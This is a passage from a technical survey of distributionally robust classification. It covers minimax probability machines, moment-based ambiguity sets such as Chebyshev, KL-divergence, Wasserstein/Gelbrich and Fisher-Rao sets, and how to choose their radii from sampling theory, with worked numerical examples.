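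He and colleagues mainly claim that the network resists adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Its accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's as the changes grew. However, their simplest attack changes an image in the direction that raises the training loss, and for the MPM network that loss measures the spread and separation of whole classes. Raising it does not necessarily cause the image to be misclassified, so the attack was probably weaker against this network. When they made adversarial images specifically for the classifier being tested, the MPM network for the first CIFAR-10 category fell to 0% accuracy, as did the ordinary network.

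The MPM bound does not predict resistance to such attacks, because it covers only distributions with the given mean and covariance at the last layer, and altering the images changes those moments. Training also selects features with small sample variances, so the guarantee computed from those variances is likely to be too high.

### Testing between two sets of distributions

Statisticians since Peter Huber have studied the choice between sets of distributions as robust hypothesis testing. In Huber's setting, each hypothesis is the set of distributions obtained by contaminating a known distribution with a small share of arbitrary data. The two sets contain a least favourable pair, one distribution from each, whose likelihood ratio gives the best worst-case test. The same pair works at every threshold, and for independent observations the test adds up the logarithms of the ratios.

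Sets defined by moments may have no such pair. *Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (Magesh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example in which the observation can only be 0, 1 or 2. One hypothesis fixes the probabilities at 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, while the other allows any distribution with a mean of at least 0.9.

Suppose (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is the least favourable choice for the second hypothesis. Its likelihood ratio to the first is highest at the outcome 1, so at a high threshold the test accepts the second hypothesis only there, with probability 0.3. But (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which has a mean above 0.9, gives that outcome a probability of only 0.2, so it is a worse case at this threshold. Magesh and colleagues check every candidate and find that each one fails at some threshold. The Chebyshev sets behave similarly, since their worst case changes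 with the boundary.

Magesh and colleagues therefore optimise over all tests, including randomised ones. Their sets contain the distributions for which the means of chosen functions, which could be the features and their squares and products, are within η of the training averages. They prove that if the observations lie in a closed and bounded region, the problem has a saddle point, which is a test and a choice of distributions that are best replies to each other. The error that the best test can guarantee then equals the highest Bayes error in the sets, as with the 10% in the running example.

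The method computes the optimal test exactly when the number of possible observations is finite. Otherwise it solves a finite approximation, whose value converges to the true one as the approximation grows, and extends the resulting test to all observations with a guarantee on its worst-case error. It handles more than two classes and arbitrary moment functions. For two classes with exactly known means and covariances and no limit on the range of the data, the formulas for the random cut-off give the answer directly.

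### Minimax risk classifiers

*Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) also optimises over all rules, but constrains the joint distribution of features and label. The user chooses a vector of functions Φ(x, y) of the features x and label y. The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution for which the mean of Φ lies within given intervals, usually the training average plus or minus λ/√n. The minimax risk classifier is the rule, possibly randomised, with the lowest worst-case error over this set.

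The connection with Chebyshev sets is close. Suppose Φ contains, separately for each label, an indicator of the label, the features, and their squares and products. Fixing the mean of Φ exactly then fixes the proportion, mean and covariance of each class. The dual problem looks for two functions q₀ and q₁, each a linear combination of the chosen functions (quadratics, in this case), and minimises

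π₀ E[q₀(x)] + π₁ E[q₁(x)]

where each mean is over the class in question. The functions must satisfy q₀(x) ≥ 0, q₁(x) ≥ 0 and q₀(x) + q₁(x) ≥ 1 at every x. A rule whose probability of error at x is at most q_c(x) for members of class c then attains the optimal value. This is the construction behind the random cut-off, and for the running example with equal proportions it gives the same 10%.

Mazuelas and colleagues assume a finite set of possible observations, which makes this a linear program. The intervals allow for estimation error, so the optimal value is an upper bound on the true error whenever the uncertainty set contains the true distribution. Two further linear programs give the highest and lowest error that any fixed rule can have over that set. When only means and covariances are used, the lowest error is often uninformative. For the boundary x₁ = 2 in the running example, it is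 zero because the boundary perfectly separates the classes in some population with the given means and covariances.

The condition is difficult to handle because it must hold at every x, and even small greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels have 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez, 2025) imposes it only at the n training cases, with 2ᵏ − 1 constraints per case for k classes, which is three for two classes and 1,023 for ten.

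Their algorithm starts with a few constraints and a few of the functions in Φ and solves the resulting small linear program. It then adds the constraints that the solution violates most and the functions that would improve the solution most, discards those that no longer matter, and repeats. To find the most violated constraint for a case, it sorts the classes by score and adds them one at a time as long as this increases the violation, so it never lists all 2ᵏ − 1 constraints. The algorithm was up to 10 times as fast as earlier methods on large data sets and about 100 times as fast with many classes.

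Imposing the conditions only at the training cases weakens the guarantee, because it confines the adversary to those points. The worst distribution in the running example puts a fifth of each class at (2, 0), and a training set is unlikely to contain that exact point. The constraints do not involve the training labels, however, so a modeller with published class averages and unlabelled cases could still solve the program.

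Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, apply the approach to boosting, which combines many simple rules such as small decision trees. Each rule h gives a value between −1 and 1, and the label y is −1 or 1, so the mean of y·h(x) measures how well the rule agrees with the label. The ambiguity set requires this mean to be within λ of its training average for every rule, with λ set to 1/√n by default. The optimal classifier takes a weighted sum of the rules to get a score between −½ and ½, and it gives the label 1 with probability ½ plus the score. As with the random cut-off, this probability increases linearly with the score.

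Users often prefer a deterministic version, which gives each x its more probable label. Its error is at most twice that of the randomised rule, because wherever it is wrong, the randomised rule is wrong with probability at least one half. In the running example, the random cut-off between 0.75 and 4.50 becomes a fixed boundary at x₁ = 2.625, and the average worst-case error rises from 10% to 19.3%, which is close to this limit and almost the same as for the best fixed boundary. According to Mazuelas and Álvarez, the deterministic version often has the lower error on real data, which fits the Gaussian figures above.

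They also limit the damage done by wrong labels in the training data, even when someone has chosen the mistakes deliberately. Compared with an ideal classifier that the same method would produce from unlimited data with correct labels, the error of the randomised rule increases by at most

ε_opt + (ε_est + 2P + λ)‖w − w₀‖₁

Here ε_opt measures how far the solver stopped from the exact solution, ε_est is the largest error in the estimated moments, P is the share of wrong labels, and ‖w − w₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. With 10,000 cases and 5% wrong labels, λ is 0.01 and 2P is 0.1, ten times as large. The bound is then useful only if the two sets of weights are close. If they differ by 0.5 in total, these two terms allow an increase of 5.5 percentage points, but if they differ by 10, the bound exceeds 100%.

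## Ambiguity sets for estimated means and covariances

The worst-case errors so far hold for a class whose mean and covariance matrix are exactly those in the formulas. If the formulas use estimates, the guarantee covers distributions with the estimated mean and covariance instead of the true ones. When a class has a continuous distribution, its sample mean differs from its true mean with probability one, so the true distribution lies outside the Chebyshev set built from the sample.

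Even small errors in the estimates can raise the worst-case error considerably. Suppose that 20 cases of class 0 in the running example gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the first feature, but the true values are 0.3 and 1.2. Each estimate is then off by about one standard error, which is common. The boundary x₁ = 2 is 1.42 standard deviations from the true mean instead of 2, and the worst-case error is 33% instead of 20%. *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines* raises the same objection to the minimax bounds and regularises each class in proportion to the uncertainty about its moments.

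Modellers usually account for estimation error with a moment uncertainty set, which contains every mean and covariance pair they still regard as possible. The ambiguity set is then the union of the Chebyshev sets of all these pairs. The choice of uncertainty set determines how much of the guarantee still holds and whether the decision boundary moves.

### A box around the estimates

Lanckriet and colleagues already allowed for estimation error in 2002. Their set, as El Ghaoui presents it, contains every pair (μ, Σ) with

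(μ−μ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ−μ̂) ≤ ν² and ‖Σ−Σ̂‖ ≤ r

The mean may be up to ν standard deviations from its estimate, and the covariance matrix may differ from its estimate by up to r in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

To find the effect on a linear rule, fix a and b and let an adversary choose the moments. Within the limit r, the largest variance of aᵀx is aᵀΣ̂a + r‖a‖², which the adversary reaches with Σ = Σ̂ + r aaᵀ/‖a‖². The matrix Σ̂ + rI gives the same variance for every a, so it can stand in for the worst case in the formulas. The adversary then moves the mean towards the boundary. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the most that aᵀμ can gain is ν√(aᵀΣa). For class 0, a worst-case distance of κ therefore requires

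b − aᵀμ̂ ≥ (κ+ν) √(aᵀ(Σ̂+rI)a)

This is the old requirement with r added to each variance and κ+ν in place of κ. The modeller solves the ordinary minimax probability machine (MPM) with the enlarged covariances, subtracts ν from the resulting κ*, and has a worst-case error of

1/(1 + max(0, κ*−ν)²)

In the running example, setting ν = 0.5 with r = 0 lowers κ from 2 to 1.5 and raises the worst-case error from 0.200 to 0.308, but leaves the boundary at x₁ = 2. If r is also raised to 0.5, the first feature's variance becomes 1.5 in class 0 and 4.5 in class 1, and the worst-case error rises to 0.374. The boundary moves to x₁ = 2.20 because adding r increases class 0's variance by a larger fraction than class 1's.

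El Ghaoui concludes that regularisation takes care of covariance errors, while errors in the mean affect the misclassification probability. That is right about the boundary, but r also lowers κ* and so weakens the guarantee. In El Ghaoui's illustration, κ* is 2.87, which gives a worst-case error of 11%. Uncertainty in the mean alone, with ν = 1.87, reduces κ to 1 and raises the worst-case error to 50%.

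The subtraction is this simple only if ν is the same for both classes. With ν₀ and ν₁, the best κ for a direction scaled so that aᵀ(μ̂₁−μ̂₀) = 1 is

(1 − ν₀s₀ − ν₁s₁)/(s₀+s₁)

The direction may now change too. The objective is a concave function divided by a convex one, so every local optimum is again global. If the modeller trusts the mean of class 0 but allows ν₁ = 0.5 for class 1, the boundary in the example moves to x₁ = 1.67, and the worst-case error is 26.5%.

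A similar shift appears outside classification in *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026), where constraints on complex-valued payoffs must hold with a prescribed probability. When the mean may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid of size ζ, the multiplier on the standard deviation grows by √ζ, so √ζ has the same role as ν.

The box has two drawbacks. First, r depends on the units. Recording a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so an r that mattered before no longer does. Second, the box limits the errors in the mean and the covariance separately, so the adversary can push both to their limits at once, even though a sample is less likely to produce large errors in both than in only one.

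### A divergence between pairs of moments

Nguyen and colleagues replace the two limits with a single radius ρ. They measure how far a candidate pair (μ, Σ) is from the estimates by

D = (μ−μ̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ−μ̂) + Tr(Σ̂Σ⁻¹) − log det(Σ̂Σ⁻¹) − d

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. The other three are zero when Σ = Σ̂ and positive otherwise. The moment uncertainty set is the ball of all pairs with D ≤ ρ.

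D is twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the estimated moments to a Gaussian with the candidate moments, meaning twice the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities when the data come from the first. The class itself need not be Gaussian, because D depends only on moments. If the cases are Gaussian and Σ̂ uses the divisor n, then nD is the usual likelihood-ratio statistic for testing the candidate moments against the sample. The ball then contains the candidates that this test would not reject, at a level that depends on ρ.

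The divergence is not symmetric. With one feature, an estimated variance of 1 and no error in the mean, D is 0.64 for a true variance of 4 and 1.61 for a true variance of 1/4. The ball therefore allows larger underestimates of the variance than overestimates. At ρ = 0.5, the true variance can be anywhere from 0.42 to 3.31. Swapping the two pairs in the formula would change this range to 0.30 to 2.36. The first range is more cautious because it includes larger variances, which are the dangerous ones.

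Unlike the box, the ball does not depend on units. If every x becomes Ax + t for an invertible matrix A and a vector t, the estimated and candidate moments change together and D stays the same. However, Σ̂ must be invertible, as in quadratic discriminant analysis, so with too few cases the modeller first has to adjust it to make it invertible.

The ball is also not always convex. Take two features, Σ̂ = I and ρ = 1. The covariance matrices diag(6.3, 1) and diag(1, 6.3) both have D = 0.999 and are in the ball, but their average, diag(3.65, 3.65), has D = 1.14 and is not. The ball can therefore include a matrix with a very large error in one variance but exclude one with fairly large errors in both. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the nonconvexity to the log-determinant and note that switching to inverse covariance matrices does not remove it. The ball is convex when ρ is below log 2 − ½, about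 0.19, because no variance in it is then more than twice its estimate, and D is convex over that range.

Swapping the arguments would remove the problem. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) uses the divergence in that order for noise in control systems. Its ambiguity set is convex in the mean μ and the second-moment matrix M = Σ + μμᵀ, because the quadratic terms in μ cancel in these variables and leave a convex function, a linear term minus log det(M − μμᵀ).

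Nguyen and colleagues accept the ambiguity set's awkward shape because it is still a union of Chebyshev sets, one for each mean-covariance pair in the ball. Any worst-case or best-case problem over the set therefore splits into an inner problem over distributions with fixed moments and an outer problem over the moments. The inner problem is often a known one. The outer problem is hard in general and has to be handled case by case.

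### The worst-case error over the divergence ball

For a hyperplane boundary, the outer layer is easy. The inner layer is the one-sided bound, so the outer layer reduces to finding the pair in the ball with the smallest κ.

The first step is to reduce the d features to one, the weighted sum aᵀx. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum of a term for aᵀx and a term for the other features given aᵀx. Only the mean and variance of aᵀx affect κ, so the adversary can set the second term to zero without losing anything, and the problem no longer depends on d.

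Now measure aᵀx from its estimated mean, in estimated standard deviations. The boundary is at κ̂. Suppose the true mean is m, shifted towards the boundary, and the true standard deviation is σ. Then κ = (κ̂−m)/σ, and the ball requires

m²/σ² + 1/σ² + 2 log σ − 1 ≤ ρ

In this form the problem is not convex, but the substitution u = 1/σ and s = m/σ makes it so:

minimise κ̂u − s subject to s² + u² − 2 log u − 1 ≤ ρ

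The objective is linear, and the constraint function is convex because −log u is convex. At the minimum, s = (1−u²)/(κ̂u). Substituting this into the constraint leaves one equation in u, which bisection solves quickly.

For κ̂ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the solution is u = 0.644 and s = 0.454. The worst κ is 0.835 and the worst-case error is 0.589, up from 0.200 at ρ = 0. The table shows how this error grows with the radius.

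| ρ | True standard deviation, in estimated ones | Shift of the mean | Worst κ | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 1.83 | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 58.9% |
| 1.61 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

For small radii, the worst κ is approximately

κ̂ − √(ρ(1 + κ̂²/2))

The 1 comes from the mean and the κ̂²/2 from the covariance, so the covariance matters more when the boundary is farther from the class. Because of the square root, even a radius of 0.01 weakens the guarantee by three percentage points.

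In the last row, the mean has reached the boundary and the guarantee is lost. This happens at ρ = log(1+κ̂²), because the largest mean shift the ball allows is √(e^ρ − 1). On the Pima diabetes data, where κ* was 0.67, a radius of 0.37 is enough to remove the guarantee.

Part of the loss remains even if both classes are Gaussian. When their moments may be anywhere in the ball with ρ = 0.5, the worst-case error at κ = 0.835 is 20%, compared with 2.3% at the estimated moments.

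If the two classes have the same radius ρ, the boundary does not move. For any fixed ρ, the worst κ rises with κ̂, so the rule that maximises the smaller κ̂ also maximises the smaller worst κ. In the running example the robust rule is still x₁ = 2, but its worst-case error is now above 50%. Different radii move the boundary. With ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.5, it shifts to x₁ = 1.12, and each class has a worst-case error of about 45%. These radii might suit a well-documented class 0 and a class 1 with few cases.

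### Sets based on Wasserstein distance

The other popular way to measure distance between distributions is by transport. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats moment sets and Wasserstein balls as two separate lines of work on robust classification.

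They meet in the Gelbrich distance, which compares only moments:

G² = ‖μ−μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ΣΣ̂^½)^½)

With one feature, this is (μ−μ̂)² + (σ−σ̂)². Taşkesen and colleagues explain that G is never larger than the 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions with these moments, and equals it when both are Gaussian. The moment set G ≤ ε therefore contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the original one, so any guarantee over the moment set also holds over the Wasserstein ball.

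For a linear rule the adversary can trade a shift in the mean against a wider spread, and class 0 has a worst-case distance of at least κ when

b − aᵀμ̂ ≥ κ√(aᵀΣ̂a) + ε√(1+κ²) ‖a‖

At ε = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, the worst-case errors in the running example are 40% for class 0 and 30% for class 1. Class 0 has the larger error because it is narrower, so a shift of half a unit affects it more. The best boundary is x₁ = 2.29, where both worst-case errors are 33%.

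Like the box, the Gelbrich set depends on units, so a modeller who mixes incomes and ages must rescale them first. Unlike the divergence ball, it works with a singular Σ̂, because ε allows spread even in directions where the sample has none. It is also convex in the mean and the second-moment matrix.

Nguyen and colleagues decided against Wasserstein balls for a reason specific to their optimistic rule. Finding the Gaussian in such a ball that best explains an observation is usually not a convex problem. They also rejected balls that reweight the training cases, which give unreasonable estimates when one assumes no shape for the distribution. Every distribution in such a ball puts all its probability on the training cases, so a new observation has probability zero under all of them.

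### Covariance sets as regularisers

Adding r to the diagonal of a covariance matrix is an old way to stabilise an estimate, and the box derives it from a model of the error. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* that other covariance sets lead to other familiar regularisers.

Bui and colleagues study advice for people whom a model has turned down, such as a loan applicant who asks what to change. Because the lender may retrain the model before the applicant has followed the advice, they approximate the model near the applicant by a linear rule, a minimax probability machine (MPM) fitted to artificial cases, and let the covariance of each class vary.

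They keep the means fixed and prove a result that holds for any set of covariance matrices. Let τ_c(a) be the largest standard deviation of aᵀx that the set allows for class c. The best rule minimises τ₀(a) + τ₁(a) under the usual constraint on the means, and κ* is the reciprocal of the minimum. The set therefore affects the rule and κ* only through τ. As with the ordinary MPM, assuming Gaussian classes leaves the boundary unchanged. In the table, ŝ stands for √(aᵀΣ̂a), and the last two columns apply a radius of 0.5 to both classes of the running example.

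| What the radius limits | Largest standard deviation | Effect on the MPM | Boundary | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of Σ−Σ̂ | √(ŝ² + r‖a‖²) | Adds r to each variance | x₁ = 2.20 | 23.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | ŝ + ε‖a‖ | Adds a penalty on the length of a | x₁ = 2.25 | 30.8% |
| Fisher-Rao distance | e^(ρ/2) ŝ | Reweights the classes | x₁ = 2 | 29.2% |
| D with arguments swapped | 1.54 ŝ at ρ = 0.5 | Reweights the classes | x₁ = 2 | 37.1% |
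| D | 1.82 ŝ at ρ = 0.5 | Reweights the classes | x₁ = 2 | 45.3% |

The Fisher-Rao distance is computed from the logarithms of the factors by which variances change, so it too does not depend on units. The last row follows from the convex problem above with s = 0 and is not in Bui and colleagues' paper. The errors cannot be used to rank the sets, because a radius of 0.5 is not comparable across rows.

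The sets behave differently when one class has a much larger radius than the other. In an example from Bui and colleagues, both classes have variances 5 and 1 and a covariance of 2, and their means are (0, 0) and (−10, 0). The ordinary MPM boundary, x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 = 0, uses the correlation and is 5 standard deviations from each mean. Suppose the radius of the class at the origin grows without limit, to protect that class. With the Frobenius or Wasserstein set, the boundary tends to x₁ = −10. This is only 4.47 standard deviations from the origin under the original covariance, so the extra protection has brought the boundary closer. This happens because the spherical term dominates the covariance matrix, and the correlation is lost. With the Fisher-Rao set or the swapped divergence, the boundary tends to x₁ − 2x₂ + 10 = 0, which is 10 standard deviations from the origin.

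This is a fair argument for reweighting when the estimated correlations are reliable, but a poor one when they come from thirty cases and sixty features. The problem then is spurious correlations, which reweighting multiplies by a constant but does not remove.

Bui and colleagues tested the Fisher-Rao version on data about German credit, small-business loans and students, each with a second, shifted sample for training later models. Advice from a standard method that ignores retraining worked on the current model in at least 95% of cases, but on later models in only 53%, 14% and 31%. Advice from their method worked on later models about as well as advice from existing robust methods, and it required smaller changes from the applicant.

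Maldonado and colleagues added a similar penalty, a margin term, to the MPM, but its weight is a tuning constant. With the Wasserstein set, the weight depends on a distance ε, which also appears in the guarantee.

Ambiguity about quantities other than covariances can also lead to regularisation. In the minimax risk classifiers of Bondugula and colleagues, the margins of error around the estimated means become a penalty on the absolute size of each weight in the dual problem. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the algorithm can work with only some of the features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2023 result by Ho-Nguyen and Wright that robust linear classification with Wasserstein balls around individual records is equivalent to minimising a regularised ramp loss. This caps the loss from any single case and so limits the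 influence of outliers.

### Intersecting several sets

All of these sets grow as the modeller becomes less certain, but a second source of information can make them smaller. Şen and colleagues (November 2026) build one ambiguity set per source and keep only the distributions that belong to every set.

Exact Chebyshev sets don't work for combining two sources, since two samples almost never have the same mean and covariance, so their sets almost never share a distribution. Gelbrich sets overlap if they are large enough. Suppose the first source still gives the first feature of class 0 a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a second source gives 0.5 and 0.5, and both have ε = 0.5. For the boundary x₁ = 2, the worst-case error of class 0 is 40.4% using the first source alone and 36.0% using the second alone. The worst moments that lie in both sets are a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation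 of 1, which give κ = 1.5 and an error of 30.8%.

One can do this by hand for two small moment sets, but the problem is intractable in general. Even deciding whether several 2-Wasserstein balls have a distribution in common is NP-hard. Exact formulations grow with the product of the sample sizes, so three sources with 100 cases each give a million combinations.

Şen and colleagues use an upper bound instead. They split the loss ℓ, which for a classifier is 1 where it errs and 0 elsewhere, among the sources. Source k gets t_kℓ + q_k, where the shares t_k add up to 1 and the quadratic functions q_k add up to zero. These terms add up to ℓ, so for any distribution that lies in all the sets, the expected loss is the sum of their expectations. Each expectation is at most its worst case over that source's own set, so the sum of the separate worst cases is an upper bound on the expected loss. One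 can choose the quadratics to make this bound as low as possible.

With no quadratics and equal shares, the bound in the example is 38.2%, the average of the two separate errors. The best quadratics lower it to 30.8%, the exact value. Şen and colleagues show that the method is exact for moment sets that are convex in the mean and the second-moment matrix, as Gelbrich sets are. The divergence ball of Nguyen and colleagues is not convex in this sense at larger radii, as the example with diag(6.3, 1) shows.

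The bound is not always exact, but in a portfolio problem small enough to solve exactly, it stayed within 14% of the true value as the number of sources varied. Simpler ways of pooling the sources overshot by 33% to 51%.

The gain is larger when the second source contains information that moments cannot express. Suppose a lender has a mean and covariance for class 0 and a histogram of the first feature, which puts 3% of the class beyond x₁ = 2. If no probability in the histogram is off by more than 4 percentage points, the error there is at most 7%, compared with the 20% that exact moments allow, because the histogram rules out the hidden subgroup in the worst case. Şen and colleagues trained a neural network classifier from noisy moments and noisy histograms of a data set, without using the data directly. Compared with using either set alone, intersecting the moment and histogram sets roughly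 halved the gap to the best model that the hidden data would have allowed.

If the sources contradict each other, no distribution belongs to all the sets and the worst case is meaningless, but the upper bound may still look reasonable. The bound reveals the conflict only when the moments themselves are incompatible, so it misses conflicts between sources that agree on the moments but not on the shape of the distribution. The usual safeguard is to choose the radii so that some known distribution lies in every set.

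## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

The worst-case error over a ball of radius ρ is an upper bound on a class's actual error if the ball contains the class's true mean and covariance. Because the estimates come from a random sample, no finite radius makes this certain, so the modeller chooses the probability that the ball contains the true values, called the coverage. A small radius gives low coverage, and a large one gives a useless guarantee, as ρ = 1.61 does for the boundary x₁ = 2. Each class needs its own ball. If the samples are independent and each ball has 95% coverage, the probability that both balls contain their class's true mean and covariance is about 90%.

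### The limit of n times the divergence

Nguyen and colleagues derive the radius from the behaviour of the divergence D in large samples. Suppose that the n cases of a class are independent draws from one distribution with finite fourth moments, and that Σ̂ uses the divisor n. Let D be the divergence from the estimates to the true moments. As n grows, the distribution of nD approaches that of

HᵀH + ½ Tr(Z²)

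Here H is a vector of d independent standard normal variables, and Z is a symmetric d-by-d matrix of normal variables with mean zero. The fourth moments of the standardised features determine the variances and covariances of the entries of Z, and the third moments determine how Z is correlated with H.

The proof is short in outline. D does not change under invertible linear transformations and shifts, so one can assume that the true mean is 0 and the true covariance matrix is I. Write E for the error Σ̂ − I. Then

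D = μ̂ᵀμ̂ + Tr(E) − log det(I+E)

For small E, log det(I+E) is approximately Tr(E) − ½Tr(E²). The terms in Tr(E) cancel and leave D ≈ μ̂ᵀμ̂ + ½Tr(E²). By the central limit theorem, √n μ̂ tends to H and √n E tends to Z, so nD tends to HᵀH + ½Tr(Z²). D is quadratic in the errors, and each error shrinks like 1/√n, so a radius with constant coverage shrinks like 1/n.

For Gaussian data, the limit HᵀH + ½Tr(Z²) has a chi-square distribution with d(d+3)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each distinct entry of the mean and covariance matrix. The first term is a sum of d squared independent standard normals. The diagonal entries of Z have variance 2 and the others have variance 1, so the second term is a sum of d(d+1)/2 squared independent standard normals. H and Z are independent because the third central moments are zero, so the degrees of freedom add.

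D is twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians, so n times the Kullback-Leibler divergence tends to half a chi-square variable. Nguyen and colleagues state this correctly in their main text, but one line of the proof in their appendix has ½ where the factor should be 2. Using that line to convert the radius into a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence would make the limit four times too high. Wilks's theorem confirms the correct version, because for Gaussian data nD is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which has a chi-square limit with one degree of freedom per parameter.

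### The chi-square radius

Let q be the quantile of this chi-square distribution at the chosen coverage. The event nD ≤ q then has about that probability, so the rule is

ρ_c = q / n_c

In the earlier sample of 20 cases, the estimated mean is 0 and the estimated standard deviation is 1, while the true values are 0.3 and 1.2. With only that feature, D is 0.122 and nD is 2.43, which is the 70th percentile of the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. A ball with 95% coverage therefore contains the true moments, but one with 50% coverage does not.

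The table applies the rule to the running example at the boundary x₁ = 2, assuming that the estimates equal the moments used so far. The rows with 20 features add 18 features that have the same mean and variance in both classes, which leaves the boundary unchanged.

| Features | Cases per class | Radius for 50% coverage | Worst-case error | Radius for 95% coverage | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
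| 2 | 100 | 0.044 | 27.0% | 0.111 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0044 | 21.9% | 0.011 | 23.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 2.29 | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.229 | 41.1% | 0.266 | 43.6% |

With two features and 100 cases, allowing for sampling error raises the worst-case error from 20% to 27%, even at 50% coverage. With 20 features and fewer than 143 cases per class, there is no guarantee. The sonar data have 60 features and about 90 cases per class, and the median radius is 21. The minimax probability machine (MPM) had κ* = 1.29 on these data, and a guarantee above zero would need about 1,900 cases per class.

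Unequal sample sizes also move the boundary. With 100 cases of class 0 and 20 of class 1, the median radii are 0.044 and 0.218. The best robust boundary is then x₁ = 1.66, closer to the class with more cases, and the worst-case error is about 36% for each class.

### Why the quantile matters little, and coverage a lot

Nguyen and colleagues use the median in their experiments. They point out that a chi-square distribution with many degrees of freedom is concentrated around its mean, so the choice of quantile hardly affects the radius. Its standard deviation is 63% of the mean for 5 degrees of freedom (two features) and 9% for 230 (twenty features). Going from 50% to 95% coverage multiplies the radius by 2.5 with two features and by only 1.16 with twenty.

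The same concentration makes the coverage very sensitive to the radius. With 20 features and 1,000 cases, the coverage is 5% at ρ = 0.196 and 95% at ρ = 0.266. A modeller who wants a guarantee should therefore take the higher quantile, which has little downside. A modest error in the chi-square approximation can also remove nearly all the coverage.

Small samples produce such an error even when the data are Gaussian. With 20 features, the average of nD is 230 in the large-sample limit, 232 at 1,000 cases, 249 at 100 and 273 at 50. The radius meant to give 95% coverage gives about 78% at 100 cases and 40% at 50.

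Non-Gaussian data can cause larger errors. Nguyen and colleagues simulated 20 strongly skewed features, each made by standardising the square of a standard normal variable. They drew 10,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes and compared the distribution of nD with the limit in their theorem. The two differed noticeably when n was below about 100 and agreed much better for larger n.

This test checks the general limit. The chi-square limit would fail it because the standardised fourth moment of these features is 15, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The diagonal entries of Z therefore have variance 14 instead of 2, and the mean of the limit is 20 + 140 + 190 = 350 instead of 230. In large samples, an ambiguity set with the chi-square radius for 95% coverage would contain the true moments only about 4% of the time.

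When the data are not Gaussian, Nguyen and colleagues suggest simulating the general limit. This requires knowing or estimating the third and fourth moments, and 20 features have 1,540 distinct third moments and 8,855 distinct fourth moments. A modeller given only means and covariances cannot run this simulation.

### A boundary depends on two numbers

The worst-case error of a linear rule depends only on the mean and variance of the weighted sum aᵀx, so a radius that allows for errors in all d(d+3)/2 moments is larger than necessary. If the direction a is chosen before seeing the data, the radius only has to cover the divergence of the weighted sum. With Gaussian data, n times that divergence has a chi-square limit with two degrees of freedom, whatever the number of features. With 1,000 cases, the radius for 95% coverage is then 0.006, and the worst-case error at x₁ = 2 is 22.3% instead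 of 43.6%.

In practice the modeller chooses a from the same data, and the MPM tends to select directions in which the sample variance happens to be small. The allowance must therefore hold for every direction at once, but it can still be smaller than one that covers the full matrix. The error in the variance along any single direction is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of Z, which is about 2√d for Gaussian data with many features. The largest value of n times the divergence over all directions is therefore about ½(2√d)² = 2d. For 20 features this is 40 instead of 230. With 1,000 cases, the resulting worst-case error is about 27%, compared with 41% for the median radius.

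For linear rules, the median radius is safer than its 50% coverage suggests. With 20 Gaussian features, the ball usually misses the true moments because of many small errors that cannot all affect one boundary. With two features this extra safety is smaller, and the median ball misses the mean and variance along a fixed direction about 11% of the time.

### Bounds for finite samples

The limit theorem gives no guarantee at any particular sample size, but concentration inequalities do, because they bound how far an average of independent cases is likely to stray from its expectation. They require an assumption about the tails, since a sample of any finite size could miss a rare and very distant subgroup.

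Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2003), in *Estimating the moments of a random vector with applications*, proved a bound on the error of the sample mean that does not involve the number of features, and applied it to the robust minimax classifier. A bound of this type is easy to derive if every member of the class is within a distance R of the mean. The average length of the error μ̂ − μ is then at most R/√n. Replacing one case changes that length by at most 2R/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that no single case can change much, gives

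‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ (R/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1−δ. For class 0 with R = 4, 100 cases and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 1.38. The corresponding Gaussian figure is 0.245. An allowance of 1.38 uses up more than two-thirds of the distance from the mean to the boundary at x₁ = 2 and raises the worst-case error to 72%, even if the covariance is known exactly. The number of features also returns through R, since d features with variance 1 require R to be at least √d.

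In *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017) put high-probability bounds on the moments into the MPM itself and minimise the resulting worst-case error. If the error in the mean has length at most β and the error in the covariance matrix has Frobenius norm at most r, the requirement for class 0 becomes

b − aᵀμ̂ ≥ κ√(aᵀ(Σ̂+rI)a) + β‖a‖

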